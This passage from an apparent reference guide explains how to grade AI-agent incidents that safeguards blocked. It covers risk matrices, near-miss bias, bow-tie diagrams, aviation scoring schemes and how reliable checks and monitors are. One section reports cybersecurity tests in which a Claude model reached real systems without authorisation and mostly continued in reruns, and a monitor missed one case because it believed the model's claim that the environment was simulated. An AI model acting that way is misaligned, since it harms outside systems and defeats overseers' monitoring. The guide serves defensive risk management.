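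The layout of a matrix can strengthen this incentive. In the example matrix that Pickering and Cowley reproduce, a catastrophic consequence is a high risk even in the "rare" row. They note that many matrices would rate being struck by a meteorite as more than a low risk. With the example matrix, no improvement to a permission check can bring a catastrophic deletion below high, so a team that needs a medium or low rating can get it only by lowering the severity.

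*Designing Risk Matrices*, a technical note from the process safety consultancy Primatech, addresses this problem in process hazard analysis, a structured review of what could go wrong in a chemical plant. The team assumes that all safeguards fail when it rates severity, so an added safeguard can lower only the likelihood. The note acknowledges that some teams credit certain safeguards, such as passive ones, in severity, but warns that this may break the rules in some jurisdictions. If every scenario in the most severe column requires further action, adding safeguards can never be enough. The note therefore recommends including a likelihood level low enough that even the most severe scenario needs no further risk reduction.

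This arrangement prevents double counting of a blocking safeguard and removes one motive for it. Both benefits come from rules the company adds, because a two-axis grid works just as well without them. Primatech says process safety has no industry or government standard for risk matrices, so companies build them by intuition.

### How people judge near misses

A blocked action may look less serious than it was, even to a grader under no pressure to score low. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

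In a second set of studies, participants given information about near misses chose a riskier option than those without it. In one of these experiments, shown in screenshots in Dillon and Tinsley's electronic companion to the paper, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group saw a final paragraph about near misses. The difference between the groups' choices could therefore be attributed to that paragraph.

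Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the statistical risk they would calculate. In their experiments, near misses lowered the felt risk without necessarily lowering participants' estimates of the probability of failure. This suggests that a grader who feels safer after a block might choose a lower severity, even if their estimate of the failure probability hasn't changed. If they then use that probability to reduce the likelihood as usual, they count the safeguard twice. The experiments can't confirm this, because participants rated managers and chose between options rather than grading events for severity and likelihood.

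These near misses also involved luck, whereas a permission check blocks a command by design, which probably makes blocked actions more reassuring. *Interpreting Near Misses* (Sandman, 2014), a column for workplace health specialists, describes research by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin that distinguishes "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. People who heard about a resilient near miss took substantially fewer precautions than people with no information about near misses, while those who heard about a vulnerable one took about as many. An incident report that credits the permission check with stopping the agent describes a resilient near miss.

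Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged people to reduce the risk. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise. Nobody has repeated these experiments with AI agent incidents, but the range of settings makes it plausible that the effect would carry over.

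Process safety engineers have described the same tendency in terms closer to a risk matrix. They find that people misread a near miss as a frequent event with minor consequences, when it was a rare event that could have had severe ones. For the agent, this means recording (1, 5) and overlooking (5, 4). If someone later lowers the likelihood because the check rarely fails, the recorded grade becomes the mismatched pair (1, 4). An incident analyst could make the first entry and a risk manager could change it months later without either noticing an error.

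Some reassurance after a near miss is reasonable. Sandman points out that if people don't know how often a dangerous behaviour ends in an accident, each near miss without an accident is evidence that accidents are rare. A run of successful blocks is also evidence that a check works, but weaker evidence than it may feel. A check that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 36%, of blocking 20 attempts in a row. Twenty straight blocks would therefore rule out a very poor check but not this one. They also aren't evidence about how much harm a deletion would do, so they should affect only the likelihood grade.

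*How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, that compared ways of presenting risks to readers. They showed that a matrix is not always clearer than text, and that labels which grow geometrically help when the underlying scales also grow geometrically. Neither experiment measured how often graders count a safeguard twice. The argument that matrices invite this error rests on their structure, the wording of guidance and what psychologists have found about similar judgements.

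### Whether clear definitions solve the problem

Defenders of matrices blame most of these faults on careless use. Talbot (2017), who writes on security risk management and often uses matrices, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation. He sees matrices as a way to sort risks into rough priorities and start a discussion. In another article, Talbot adds that Cox was urging caution and that many readers have mistaken this for condemnation.

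Talbot's main remedy is to state each risk precisely, naming the consequence, the asset at risk, the source of the threat and the event. He also recommends separate entries for outcomes that differ greatly. For example, slipping on water from a leaking kitchen pipe could become three risks: a minor injury, a major injury and a death.

This would prevent much of the double counting in the agent example. A statement in Talbot's form might be "The company loses $1,000,000 because a coding agent deletes the customer database." That fixes the severity, so a grader can't enter $100 or the $50,095 average without contradicting the statement. The likelihood has to be that of the whole statement, which is once a year. HB 436 similarly includes the consequence in the description of the risk.

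But a precise statement doesn't guarantee that anyone grades the serious outcome. "The check blocks a deletion command, at a cost of $100 in staff time" is just as precise. Talbot asks graders to use the worst credible scenario, which should include the deletion. However, a grader who trusts the check may decide that a deletion isn't credible. The check has then lowered the severity, and the grader can still use it to lower the likelihood.

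Talbot's own worked example shows that likelihood and consequence ratings can describe different events even when the risk statement is well defined. The stated risk is a minor injury from slipping on the water. His hypothetical assessors raise the likelihood from "unlikely" to "possible" after finding more than seven such injuries in ten years. They also raise the consequence from "insignificant" to "negligible", the next level up on his scale, because an internal committee might scrutinise the matter. Unless every minor injury leads to such scrutiny, the consequence rating describes a rarer event than the likelihood rating does. This mismatch does little harm because it overstates the risk and involves no safeguard.

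Talbot expects that independent teams with good definitions would reach similar, if not identical, rankings. He offers no data, but this would be fairly easy to test by giving several teams the same blocked actions to rank.

Listing separate outcomes as separate entries has its own risk, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". An analyst who divides one safety issue into several accidents makes each look smaller. Suppose the customer data sits in ten databases, each worth $1,000,000, and the agent deletes one a year, with each equally likely to be deleted. If the company lists each database as its own risk, every entry has a likelihood of 0.1 a year and a grade of (5, 3), although the deletions together are still (5, 4). The analyst can detect the split by adding up the ten rates, which total one deletion a year.

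## Grading severity: which safeguards to leave out

A precise risk statement stops a grader from mixing two outcomes, but it doesn't tell the grader which outcome to start from. For a blocked action, the severity grade should describe what would have happened if the block had failed. A grader can work this out in four steps:

1. Name the action the agent took.
2. Remove the safeguard that stopped it.
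3. Hold the other facts fixed.
4. State the worst credible outcome in one sentence.

For the blocked deletion, the action is "the agent issued a command to delete the customer database". "The check blocked the agent" would be a poor starting point because it already includes the safeguard. The grader then imagines that the permission check let the command through, while the agent, its credentials, the database and the backups stay as they were that day. The grader writes down the outcome in a sentence such as "The company loses its customer database, at a cost of $1,000,000", which is severity 5.

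The second step takes more care when an action must pass several safeguards in sequence. If a human reviewer would have seen the command after the check, the grader leaves out the reviewer as well. Otherwise the grader would keep the severity at $100 because of the reviewer and could then lower the likelihood for the same reason. If luck stopped the action, the grader leaves that out too, for example by assuming that a misspelled database name was spelled correctly.

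The third step keeps the grade from growing without limit. If the command was aimed at a test copy, the grade covers only the loss of that copy, however many live databases the company has. Unlike a broken valve, an agent might have gone on to do something else after the deletion. A reasonable rule is to include later actions only where there is evidence for them, such as a written plan to delete the backups next.

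These steps adapt practices from process safety and from aviation, where event scores start from a similar question. Nobody has tested whether people grading agent incidents agree more often when they follow the steps.

Process safety teams grade severity as if every safeguard fails. Primatech explains that one hazard has many variants, depending on which safeguards fail, and a team can't analyse them all, so the variant in which they all fail is the most logical choice. This differs from assuming that there are no safeguards, because their failure probabilities still go into the likelihood. The four steps are less strict, since they leave out only the blocking safeguards and keep a working backup in place.

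### What the FAA asks its panels to do

The FAA's unusually detailed instructions on severity and likelihood are a good test of whether official wording prevents double counting. Under its air traffic control manual, panels consider existing controls three times: when they decide which effects are credible, when they rate severity and when they estimate likelihood. A panel that followed only those instructions could credit the same permission check at every stage.

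Other instructions in the manual make it harder to count a safeguard twice. Panels must set severity before likelihood and independently of it, rate each credible effect separately, and write down why they chose the severity level. A panel that followed these instructions for the agent would have one line for blocked deletions and another for completed ones.

The FAA (2024) comes closer to ruling out the error. In its guidance for safety issues that involve several of its offices, it suggests thinking of likelihood as the joint probability of the barrier failures, barrier successes and other events that lead to "an outcome of a particular severity". That definition rules out the mismatched pair of $100 and once a year.

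With this wording, a panel that follows the definition of likelihood therefore won't count a safeguard twice, but a panel that treats the two ratings as separate questions about how much the controls help still can. Neither document's instructions on the two ratings include the rule that would prevent this: if severity is low because a control worked, the chance that the control fails can't also lower the likelihood.

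The manual's 30-year credibility test leaves a second gap, because it takes existing controls into account. If the company improved the permission check until it missed only one attempt in 1,000, the agent's 20 attempts a year would lead to 0.02 deletions a year, or 0.6 in 30 years, and a panel could decide that a deletion is no longer credible. The panel would then count only the 20 blocks a year at $100 each, or $2,000. The expected loss would be about $22,000 a year, because the rare deletions still account for $20,000 of it. The panel would understate the risk by a factor of 11, even without counting the check in likelihood. The four steps avoid this by leaving out the check before the panel judges what is credible.

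The manual's severity scale also differs from potential severity because it grades many near misses by how close they came to an accident. Two aircraft that pass within 100 feet of each other are a "hazardous" effect, a pass at 100 to 500 feet is "major", and a wider pass with ample time to avoid a collision is "minor". Only an accident with at least one death is "catastrophic". A controller who steps in early therefore lowers the severity of the event. This is sound as long as the grader uses the likelihood of the close pass and grades the collision on a separate line. On a similar scale for agents, a blocked deletion would be minor, and a grader who stopped there would never grade the deletion itself.

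If an aircraft was in imminent danger but avoided an accident, the FAA lets a panel use the event to predict effects at every level of severity. By the same reasoning, a blocked command is good evidence for a severity 5 entry even if the agent has never deleted anything.

One rule in the manual limits how far likelihood can lower a grade. The FAA treats a catastrophic effect as high risk, however unlikely it is, if a single failure with no backup can cause it or if one fault can disable several components at once. If a company copied this rule and classed the loss of its customer database as catastrophic, the deletion would stay in its top category as long as the permission check was the only barrier. Adding an independent second safeguard could lower the category, but improving the permission check would not.

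Vocabulary is another obstacle. The FAA's agency-wide order uses "control", "mitigation" and "safety risk control" as synonyms, so a panel cannot tell from the term whether a safeguard prevents an event or limits its effects. Graders need that distinction, which the 2024 guidance makes by separating preventative controls from mitigating ones.

Another way to avoid double counting is to replace the likelihood axis. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Severity and controls risk matrix* (2026), a tool for preventing serious workplace injuries and deaths, ranks a hazard by the severity of its potential outcome and the strength of the controls in place, and gives priority to hazards that score 10 or more. Controls that prevent exposure and controls that reduce its impact both belong on the second axis, so a grader knows where to credit each one. However, the matrix leaves out frequency, so an agent that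 attempts 200 deletions a year would get the same grade as one that attempts two, if both faced the same check.

### Sorting safeguards with a bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has a harmful event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left stop a cause from leading to the event, and safeguards on the right reduce the consequences. The FAA recommends the diagram as one way to link causes to outcomes, and has panels assign a severity to each outcome.

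Which side a safeguard falls on depends on what the grader chooses as the central event. If it is "the agent issues a deletion command", the permission check goes on the right, because it acts after the command, and it looks like something that reduces consequences. If it is "the deletion takes effect", the check goes on the left. The second choice is better for grading blocked actions, because it puts safeguards that block the action on the left and those that mitigate its effects on the right.

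| Safeguard | What it does | In the severity grade |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Refuses a command before it runs | Leave it out |
| Human approval | Lets a person reject a command before it runs | Leave it out |
| Narrow credentials | Refuse commands outside their scope and limit what the others can damage | Leave out the refusal, keep the limit |
| Sandbox | Keeps the agent's commands away from live systems | Leave it out |
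| Spending cap | Refuses a large order, or halts a series of small ones | Leave out the refusal, keep the halt |
| Backup | Restores data after a deletion | Keep it if it would have survived |

Human approval counts as a preventive safeguard only if the person decides before the command runs. Someone who reads a log the next morning can at best limit the damage. A reviewer may also change a command instead of rejecting it, for example so that it deletes only a few old records instead of all of them. The severity grade should still be based on the agent's original command, because it was the reviewer who reduced the loss.

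Narrow credentials can either prevent a loss or limit it. If an agent tries to delete a customer database that its credentials don't cover, they prevent the deletion, and the grader should ask what would have happened if they had been too broad. If the credentials cover one region's records and the agent deletes those, they limit the loss to that region.

A spending cap can also either prevent a loss or limit it. Suppose the provider enforces a $5,000 cap on the agent that over-orders $80,000 of cloud computing once a year. If the agent places a single $80,000 order, the cap blocks it and the company loses nothing, but the potential severity is still $80,000. If the agent places hundreds of small orders, the cap stops it only after the company has spent $5,000, so $5,000 is the right severity for the cases in which the cap works. A cap that only sends a warning email neither blocks the orders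 nor limits the loss.

A backup belongs on the right only if it would have survived the deletion, which rules out backups like PocketOS's. If a backup counted in the grade could credibly fail, the deletion needs two entries, one in which the backup works and one in which it fails.

### Controls that have already failed

Some measures belong on neither side of the bow-tie when someone grades a harmful command. Staff at OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, wrote *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and colleagues, 2012) for chemical companies. In the paper's terms, a control keeps a process within its normal range, a safeguard acts when controls have failed, and a mitigating safeguard reduces the impact after a loss has begun. This reference uses "safeguard" more broadly, to cover all three.

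They found that companies often listed training, operating procedures and maintenance programmes as safeguards, although these are controls. The nearest equivalents for an agent are its training and written instructions not to delete production data. Once the agent has issued the deletion command, those measures have failed for that event and can't reduce its severity. They shouldn't reduce the likelihood again either, because the figure of 20 attempts a year already reflects any effect they have.

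Lay and colleagues think it is reasonable to take credit for mitigating safeguards, as long as someone verifies them. Their example is a dike, a wall built around a storage tank to contain spills. They advise checking that it can hold 110% of the largest credible spill and that its drain valves stay closed. For a backup, the equivalent checks are whether it covers all the data and whether the agent's credentials can reach it.

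The paper also describes accidents at two sites where nobody had properly checked the safeguards. At one plant, the main cooling system failed and the emergency system turned out to be disconnected. The reactor exploded, killing four workers. At the other site, operators tested the emergency valves on a chlorine system every day by pressing the button, but never confirmed that the valves closed. Corrosion had jammed them, and a burst hose led to a large release. Similarly, a nightly message that a backup has finished doesn't confirm that the company could recover its data. Only a trial restore does, and without one a grader should be reluctant to lower the severity.

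### What agent developers use

Interviews with developers suggest that both kinds of safeguard are in use but few are mature. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for users. Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce, with preventive controls on one side and protective controls on the other.

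Seven developers described having users confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions. One agent, for example, asked for confirmation before running a function that deletes a policy. Nine described access controls, which limit the data or tools an agent can use, and three described timeouts. Fourteen described validation, often by a second AI model. Validation can fall on either side of the bow-tie, depending on whether it checks a plan before the agent carries it out or a result afterwards. Some developers designed actions so that users could undo them, a safeguard that belongs on the right side, but two pointed out that not every action can be undone.

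Thirteen of the 35 said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and 17 worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many of these controls run on language models, so they can behave differently from one attempt to the next. One developer said, "you are introducing another point of failure". A safeguard that can behave inconsistently is a poor reason to call a serious outcome not credible.

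The developers also ranked risks, and 14 of them considered how robust they thought the system was. They tended to give a risk lower priority when they trusted the system's model, tools and architecture. This is sensible for an overall ranking, but in a matrix that grades severity and likelihood separately, a developer could lower severity because they trust a safeguard and then lower likelihood for the same reason. Lee and colleagues didn't ask anyone to grade the two separately, so we can't tell from the interviews how often this happens.

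All the developers worked for one company and already had experience reducing these risks, so other developers may rely on fewer safeguards. The counts are also based on what people mentioned in interviews, so they are weak evidence of how common each safeguard is and no evidence of how well it works.

### Safeguards that change both axes

Some safeguards make harm both rarer and milder. A lower speed limit, for example, prevents some crashes and makes many of the others less severe. A strict rule that no safeguard may lower both the likelihood and severity ratings would understate the value of such safeguards, which is the main objection to it.

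The objection is right, but it doesn't justify using one effect twice. To tell the two situations apart, a grader can check whether the safeguard reduces the cost of the harmful cases it fails to prevent. The deletions that the permission check misses still cost $1,000,000, so the check lowers only the likelihood, while a backup lowers only the severity.

Credentials can pass the test for both severity and likelihood. Suppose one deletion a year gets past the permission check, and the company gives the agent new credentials that expire after each job and cover only a tenth of the customer records. Half of these deletions now fail because the credentials have expired. Each of the others destroys a tenth of the data, at a cost of $100,000. The correct entry is $100,000 at 0.5 a year, because the narrower scope reduces the severity and the expiry reduces the likelihood.

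A breaker is harder to grade. This is an automatic monitor that cuts off the agent's access when it detects a mass deletion under way. Suppose it halts 90% of the deletions that start to run, after $10,000 of damage, and the remaining 10% cost the full $1,000,000. With one executed deletion a year, the breaker produces two outcomes:

| Outcome | Severity | Likelihood | Expected loss a year | Grade | Score |
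|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The breaker halts the deletion | $10,000 | 0.9 a year | $9,000 | (3, 3) | 9 |
| The breaker fails | $1,000,000 | 0.1 a year | $100,000 | (5, 3) | 15 |

The expected loss is $109,000 a year. An entry of $10,000 at 0.1 a year counts the breaker twice, once for reducing the damage to $10,000 and again for making serious deletions ten times rarer. That entry implies a loss of $1,000 a year, which is 109 times too low. It fails the test because the deletions that happen 0.1 times a year are the ones the breaker missed, and they cost $1,000,000 each.

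The wrong entry has the same grade as the first line of the table, (3, 3), so a reader couldn't tell from the grade alone that the second line is missing. On the NPSA bands used earlier, leaving out that line lowers the risk rating from extreme to high.

A company could follow the stricter process safety rule here by assuming that the breaker fails and recording only the second line. That would simplify the form and leave out only $9,000 of the $109,000. The rule works less well when the breaker is slow. If a halted deletion cost $500,000, the rule would leave out $450,000 a year from halted cases and record only the $100,000 from cases in which the breaker fails. The FAA has panels examine every credible effect because a milder effect that happens more often can be the greater risk.

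Timeouts, spending caps and monitors that interrupt an agent mid-task work like the breaker, so agent incidents will often need two entries. If a form has room for only one, the higher grade goes in the form and the other goes in the notes.

### When isolation is only assumed

People who test AI agents often run them in a sandbox with no internet connection. Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are a good reason to treat this isolation as a safeguard that can fail, rather than as a fact about the test. In each, a Claude model taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the test. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three of the incidents, and the company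 found the fourth later.

Suppose a grader is assessing a harmful command from a similar test in which the isolation held. If the grader treats isolation as a fixed fact, the worst credible outcome is a damaged test machine, which is almost no loss. If the grader instead treats it as a blocking safeguard and removes it in the second step, the command reaches a real system.

The difference can be large even when isolation rarely fails. As an invented example, suppose an agent tries to attack a system in 500 test runs a year, the barrier is missing in one run out of 250, and each attack that reaches a real company causes a loss of $300,000. The expected loss is $600,000 a year, and a grader who assumed isolation always works would record none of it.

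Removing isolation also changes how much of the agent's behaviour the grade should cover. A permission check applies to one command at a time, but a misconfigured connection can stay open for the whole test. In the incidents Anthropic assessed, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The severity grade should therefore cover everything the agent did or tried to do during the run, not only the command that someone noticed.

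Holding the agent's behaviour fixed seems a reasonable default, and a grader who expects the agent to stop should have evidence for it. A sceptic could object that the agent attacked only because it had been told that nothing was real, so it would have acted differently if the facts had been different. The evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. In another incident, the model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

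When a test deliberately gives the model internet access, there is no isolation to leave out when grading severity, so the grade should include possible harm to real systems from the start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one such test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had intentionally connected the model to the live internet.

Anthropic believes that the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers of defence. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards built into the released versions, which is standard for this kind of test. Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning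 afterwards, would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Graders who leave isolation out of the severity grade should also leave out any other safeguard that depended on the belief that the test was isolated.

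## Grading likelihood: which safeguards remained and how reliable they are

The permission check makes deletions rarer, so it should count toward the likelihood grade, not the severity grade. To grade likelihood, a grader needs to know which safeguards stood between the command and the harm, and how often each one fails. Aviation has ready-made methods for scoring the safeguards that remained after an event, while process safety engineers have more experience checking whether a safeguard is as reliable as its owner claims.

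### Event Risk Classification

Event Risk Classification (ERC) scores a single event that has already happened. A working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed it in about 2008, mainly for airlines. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, compares it to an ordinary risk matrix with a different way of judging probability. The grader answers two questions:

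1. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

*Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021), a set of slides for an ICAO meeting, defines four possible answers to the question about barriers. The grader ignores any barrier that had already failed. "Not effective" means that the accident happened, or that only pure luck or exceptional skill prevented it. "Minimal" means that some barriers were still in place but together did little. "Limited" describes an abnormal situation that is harder to manage but still has a considerable safety margin. "Effective" typically means that there were several good barriers.

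The grader then looks up the two answers in a four-by-four grid. These scores come from the ARMS working group's own manual.

| Most credible accident outcome | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
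| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is one merged cell, because if an event could never have become an accident, as with a broken reading light, it doesn't matter which barriers remained. That leaves 13 cells, with values from 1 to 2,500.

Each row scores about five times as much as the row below it, apart from the merged one, and an event with no effective barriers scores 50 times as much as one with effective barriers. The scores therefore roughly preserve the proportions between risks, unlike scores produced by multiplying band numbers. ICAO notes that organisations can change the values.

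ERC also avoids the argument about what counts as a "similar event". As Chakib explains, the grader estimates only how close this event came to an accident, not how often it will recur.

### Scoring the blocked deletion with ERC

ERC's rows describe deaths and damage to aircraft, so the agent example needs a different measure of harm. Suppose the company treats a $1,000,000 loss as equivalent to a catastrophic accident. If the agent's command had gone through, the most credible outcome would have been the loss of the customer database, which belongs in the top row.

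The permission check was the only barrier left, and it held. "Limited" seems the best rating, because "effective" usually requires several good barriers, and it gives a score of 102. A stricter grader might choose "minimal" and score 500, while a more trusting one might choose "effective" and score 50. If the check had been switched off and the data had survived only because the database name was misspelled, the rating would be "not effective" and the score 2,500.

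Now suppose the grader answers the severity question with "no accident outcome", because the check worked and nobody lost any data. The score is then 1 whether the company had five strong safeguards or was saved by a typing error, because the question about barriers no longer has any effect. The grader has credited the check only once, so this isn't double counting. But the grader has treated the check as though it could never fail, which makes the score about 100 times too low.

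Double counting is possible in ERC too. A grader who enters "minor" because the block cost only $100, and then enters "limited" because the check is fairly reliable, gets a score of 4 instead of 102. The wording of the severity question should prevent this, since the question is about what would have happened if the event *had* escalated. Chakib adds that the answer must be the accident itself, not an intermediate point such as an agent's refusal message.

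A company can bring frequency back in by adding up the scores of all its events. Chakib describes the total as the "historic" amount of risk taken. In the example year, 19 blocked deletions at 102 and one completed deletion at 2,500 add up to 4,438. This total does not measure expected loss, because it counts both the chance that each blocked command could have become a deletion and the deletion that did happen. If the scores matched the probabilities exactly, the total would be 2 − q times the expected loss, which is nearly double. This does little harm if the company only wants to see whether its total is rising.

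### How the European scheme scores barriers

The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) is more detailed but based on the same principles. National authorities that handle aviation incident reports in the European Union must use it. Under the legal text, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) as *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), the grader combines a letter for severity with a number for probability.

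To find the letter, the grader identifies the most likely type of accident the event could have escalated to, such as a mid-air collision, and how many people it could have killed. X stands for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one, and E for injuries only. A means there was no likelihood of an accident.

To find the number, the grader works through eight barriers in a fixed order.

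| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Tactical planning | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems, and action on them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (only for certain accident types) | 1 |

The grader finds the barrier that stopped the event and marks it "stopped". Barriers earlier in the order get no credit, because they didn't prevent anything. The grader marks each later barrier as remaining (known or assumed), failed (known or assumed) or not applicable, then adds the weights of the stopping barrier and the remaining barriers. Half of that sum, rounded up, is the barrier score, from 0 (the accident happened) to 9.

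An untested barrier therefore counts at full weight, just like the barrier that stopped the event. Suppose two large airliners are on course to collide until the crews respond to a warning. The warning system stopped the event, which adds 3 to the sum of the weights. If the grader assumes that late recovery and protections would also have been available, the sum is 5, the barrier score is 3, and the event is X3, an "elevated" risk. If the grader instead finds that both would have failed, the sum is 3, the barrier score is 2, and the event is X2, a "high" risk. EASA assigns X3 a value of 1,000 and X2 a value of 10,000, so an assumption about two untested barriers changes the result tenfold.

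A reasonable argument for this rule is that an event a warning system stopped with two more barriers behind it was further from disaster than one it stopped with none. The weakness is that a barrier rated "remaining assumed" counts as much as one rated "remaining known". A company that used the scheme to grade agent incidents could get credit for a backup that nobody had ever restored.

The two schemes treat luck differently. ERC places an event that only luck prevented from becoming an accident in the "not effective" column and gives no credit for the luck. ERCS includes "providence" in barrier 7 and gives it a weight of 1, which lowers the numerical value tenfold. This has little effect on priorities for the worst accidents, because X1 is still high risk. EASA risk manager Pelchen-Medwed (2023) points out in the slides *European Risk Classification Scheme* that luck is sometimes the only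 barrier left in a serious incident, and suggests using the highest scores to find such incidents among large numbers of reports.

ERCS largely keeps safeguards out of severity, since the severity letter depends on the accident that could have happened. The exceptions are the letter A, which makes the barriers irrelevant as ERC's merged row does, and barrier 7, which covers measures that reduce the harm. A grader who chose a milder letter because a protection would have limited the harm, and then added that protection's weight, would count it twice.

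The weights are hard to apply to agents. A permission check could count as part of the system's design, with a weight of 5, or as a procedure, with a weight of 3. If it were the only remaining safeguard in the top row, the value would be 1,000 or 10,000 respectively, compared with 1,000,000 for a completed accident. If we read those ratios as probabilities, the check fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in 100. At q = 0.05 it fails once in 20, so the fixed weights would understate its failure rate by a factor of 5 to 50.

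### Limits of the aviation methods

According to ICAO, ERC was intended only for aviation, and even there an organisation such as a maintenance company must first develop a barrier model for its own work. The method applies only to events that have already happened, so the ARMS group developed a separate one for assessing future risks. ICAO also lists three weaknesses: ERC assumes accidents follow a linear chain of causes, nobody has reviewed the process since 2010, and the working group no longer meets.

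ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) still includes ERC among the risk management methods it compares. It also warns that parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody designed. This is a serious concern for agents because, unlike a fuel leak, an agent that meets one barrier can look for a way around it.

ICAO argues that ERC is much less subjective than an ordinary matrix because it scores only past events, but ICAO gives no measurements of how well graders agree. Chakib thinks a good understanding of the barriers in typical scenarios can reduce the remaining subjectivity. A company with a new coding agent hasn't had the decades that airlines have had to build that understanding, so its graders would probably disagree more about whether a check was "limited" or "effective".

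For agents, ERC's two questions are its most useful part, but its scores and weights need to be replaced with evidence about the particular safeguards.

### How much a run of blocks proves

The fact that a check worked once says very little about how often it will fail. Suppose it has blocked n attempts and never missed one. If its failure probability is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

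q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one block, the bound is 0.95, because a check that missed 19 commands out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of blocking the only one it had faced. The next table shows how slowly the bound falls and what it would mean for an agent that makes 20 attempts a year.

| Blocks with no failure | 95% upper bound on q | Deletions a year at that bound | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
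| 1 | 0.95 | 19 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2 |

When n is large, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation. A company needs about 3,000 blocks without a failure to claim that a check misses no more than one command in 1,000.

At 20 attempts a year, observing even 60 blocks would take three years, and by then the company would probably have changed the model or its tools. Deliberate testing is much faster because the company can run several hundred harmful commands against a copy of the database and record how many get through.

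This only works if the test commands resemble those the agent will try and each is a separate trial. A check that compares commands with a fixed list will always respond to the same command in the same way, so repeating one command 60 times amounts to a single test. Sixty commands that differ only in the name of the database may not be much better.

A record with failures in it is also less precise than it looks. In the example year, the check blocked 19 attempts and missed one, which gives an estimate of 0.05 for q. The 95% upper bound is about 0.22, or 4.3 deletions a year. The bands are wide enough that both figures fall in likelihood band 4, so the grader doesn't need to know q very accurately here.

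The upper bound is deliberately cautious, and some graders will prefer a middle estimate. For a clean record, a common one is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which follows from treating every value of q as equally plausible before the first attempt. It gives 0.33 after one block and about 0.016 after 60. Either approach is defensible if the grader writes down which one they used, but it is not defensible to enter q = 0 because the check has never failed.

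### Where claimed failure rates come from

Many companies will have no test record and will look for a published figure instead. British regulators saw problems with this after the fuel depot at Buncefield exploded in December 2005. They asked the operators of similar sites to use LOPA, the layer of protection analysis described earlier, to analyse the risk of overfilling a tank, and a regulatory team reviewed the studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application of Layer of Protection Analysis* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the faults the team found, but doesn't count how many studies had each one. Chambers and Pearson worked for the Health and Safety Executive and its laboratory but wrote in their own names.

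Some operators claimed that their staff would make an error only once in 1,000 opportunities. They took the figure from an annex to an international standard, where the data are generic and of unknown origin. Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive considered this a very low error rate that needed strong supporting evidence. One engineer could justify his company's figures only by saying that it had always used them.

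Chambers and Pearson list several kinds of evidence that could support a claim, including a good historical record from the same site, records from similar sites, systematic analysis and manufacturers' data. They quote the official guidance for the fuel sites, under which data should preferably come from the operation under review, or at least a similar one, and manufacturers' data needs care because it may come from idealised conditions. By the same reasoning, the best evidence that a check on an agent is reliable would be its record against that agent's commands in the same company's systems. A supplier's claim that its filter blocks 99% of harmful commands would be weaker evidence.

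A claimed figure may also cover only part of a safeguard. Some studies used a radar sensor's failure rate for the whole tank gauge. Others claimed credit for an alarm without saying who would respond to it or how they would stop the flow of fuel.

It is easy to make the same mistake with monitors for AI agents. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful commands while they wait in a queue, staff respond in time to 80% of its alerts, and the button that cancels the command works 99% of the time. The whole safeguard then works in about 75% of cases (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99). Its q is about 0.25, five times the 0.05 for the monitor alone.

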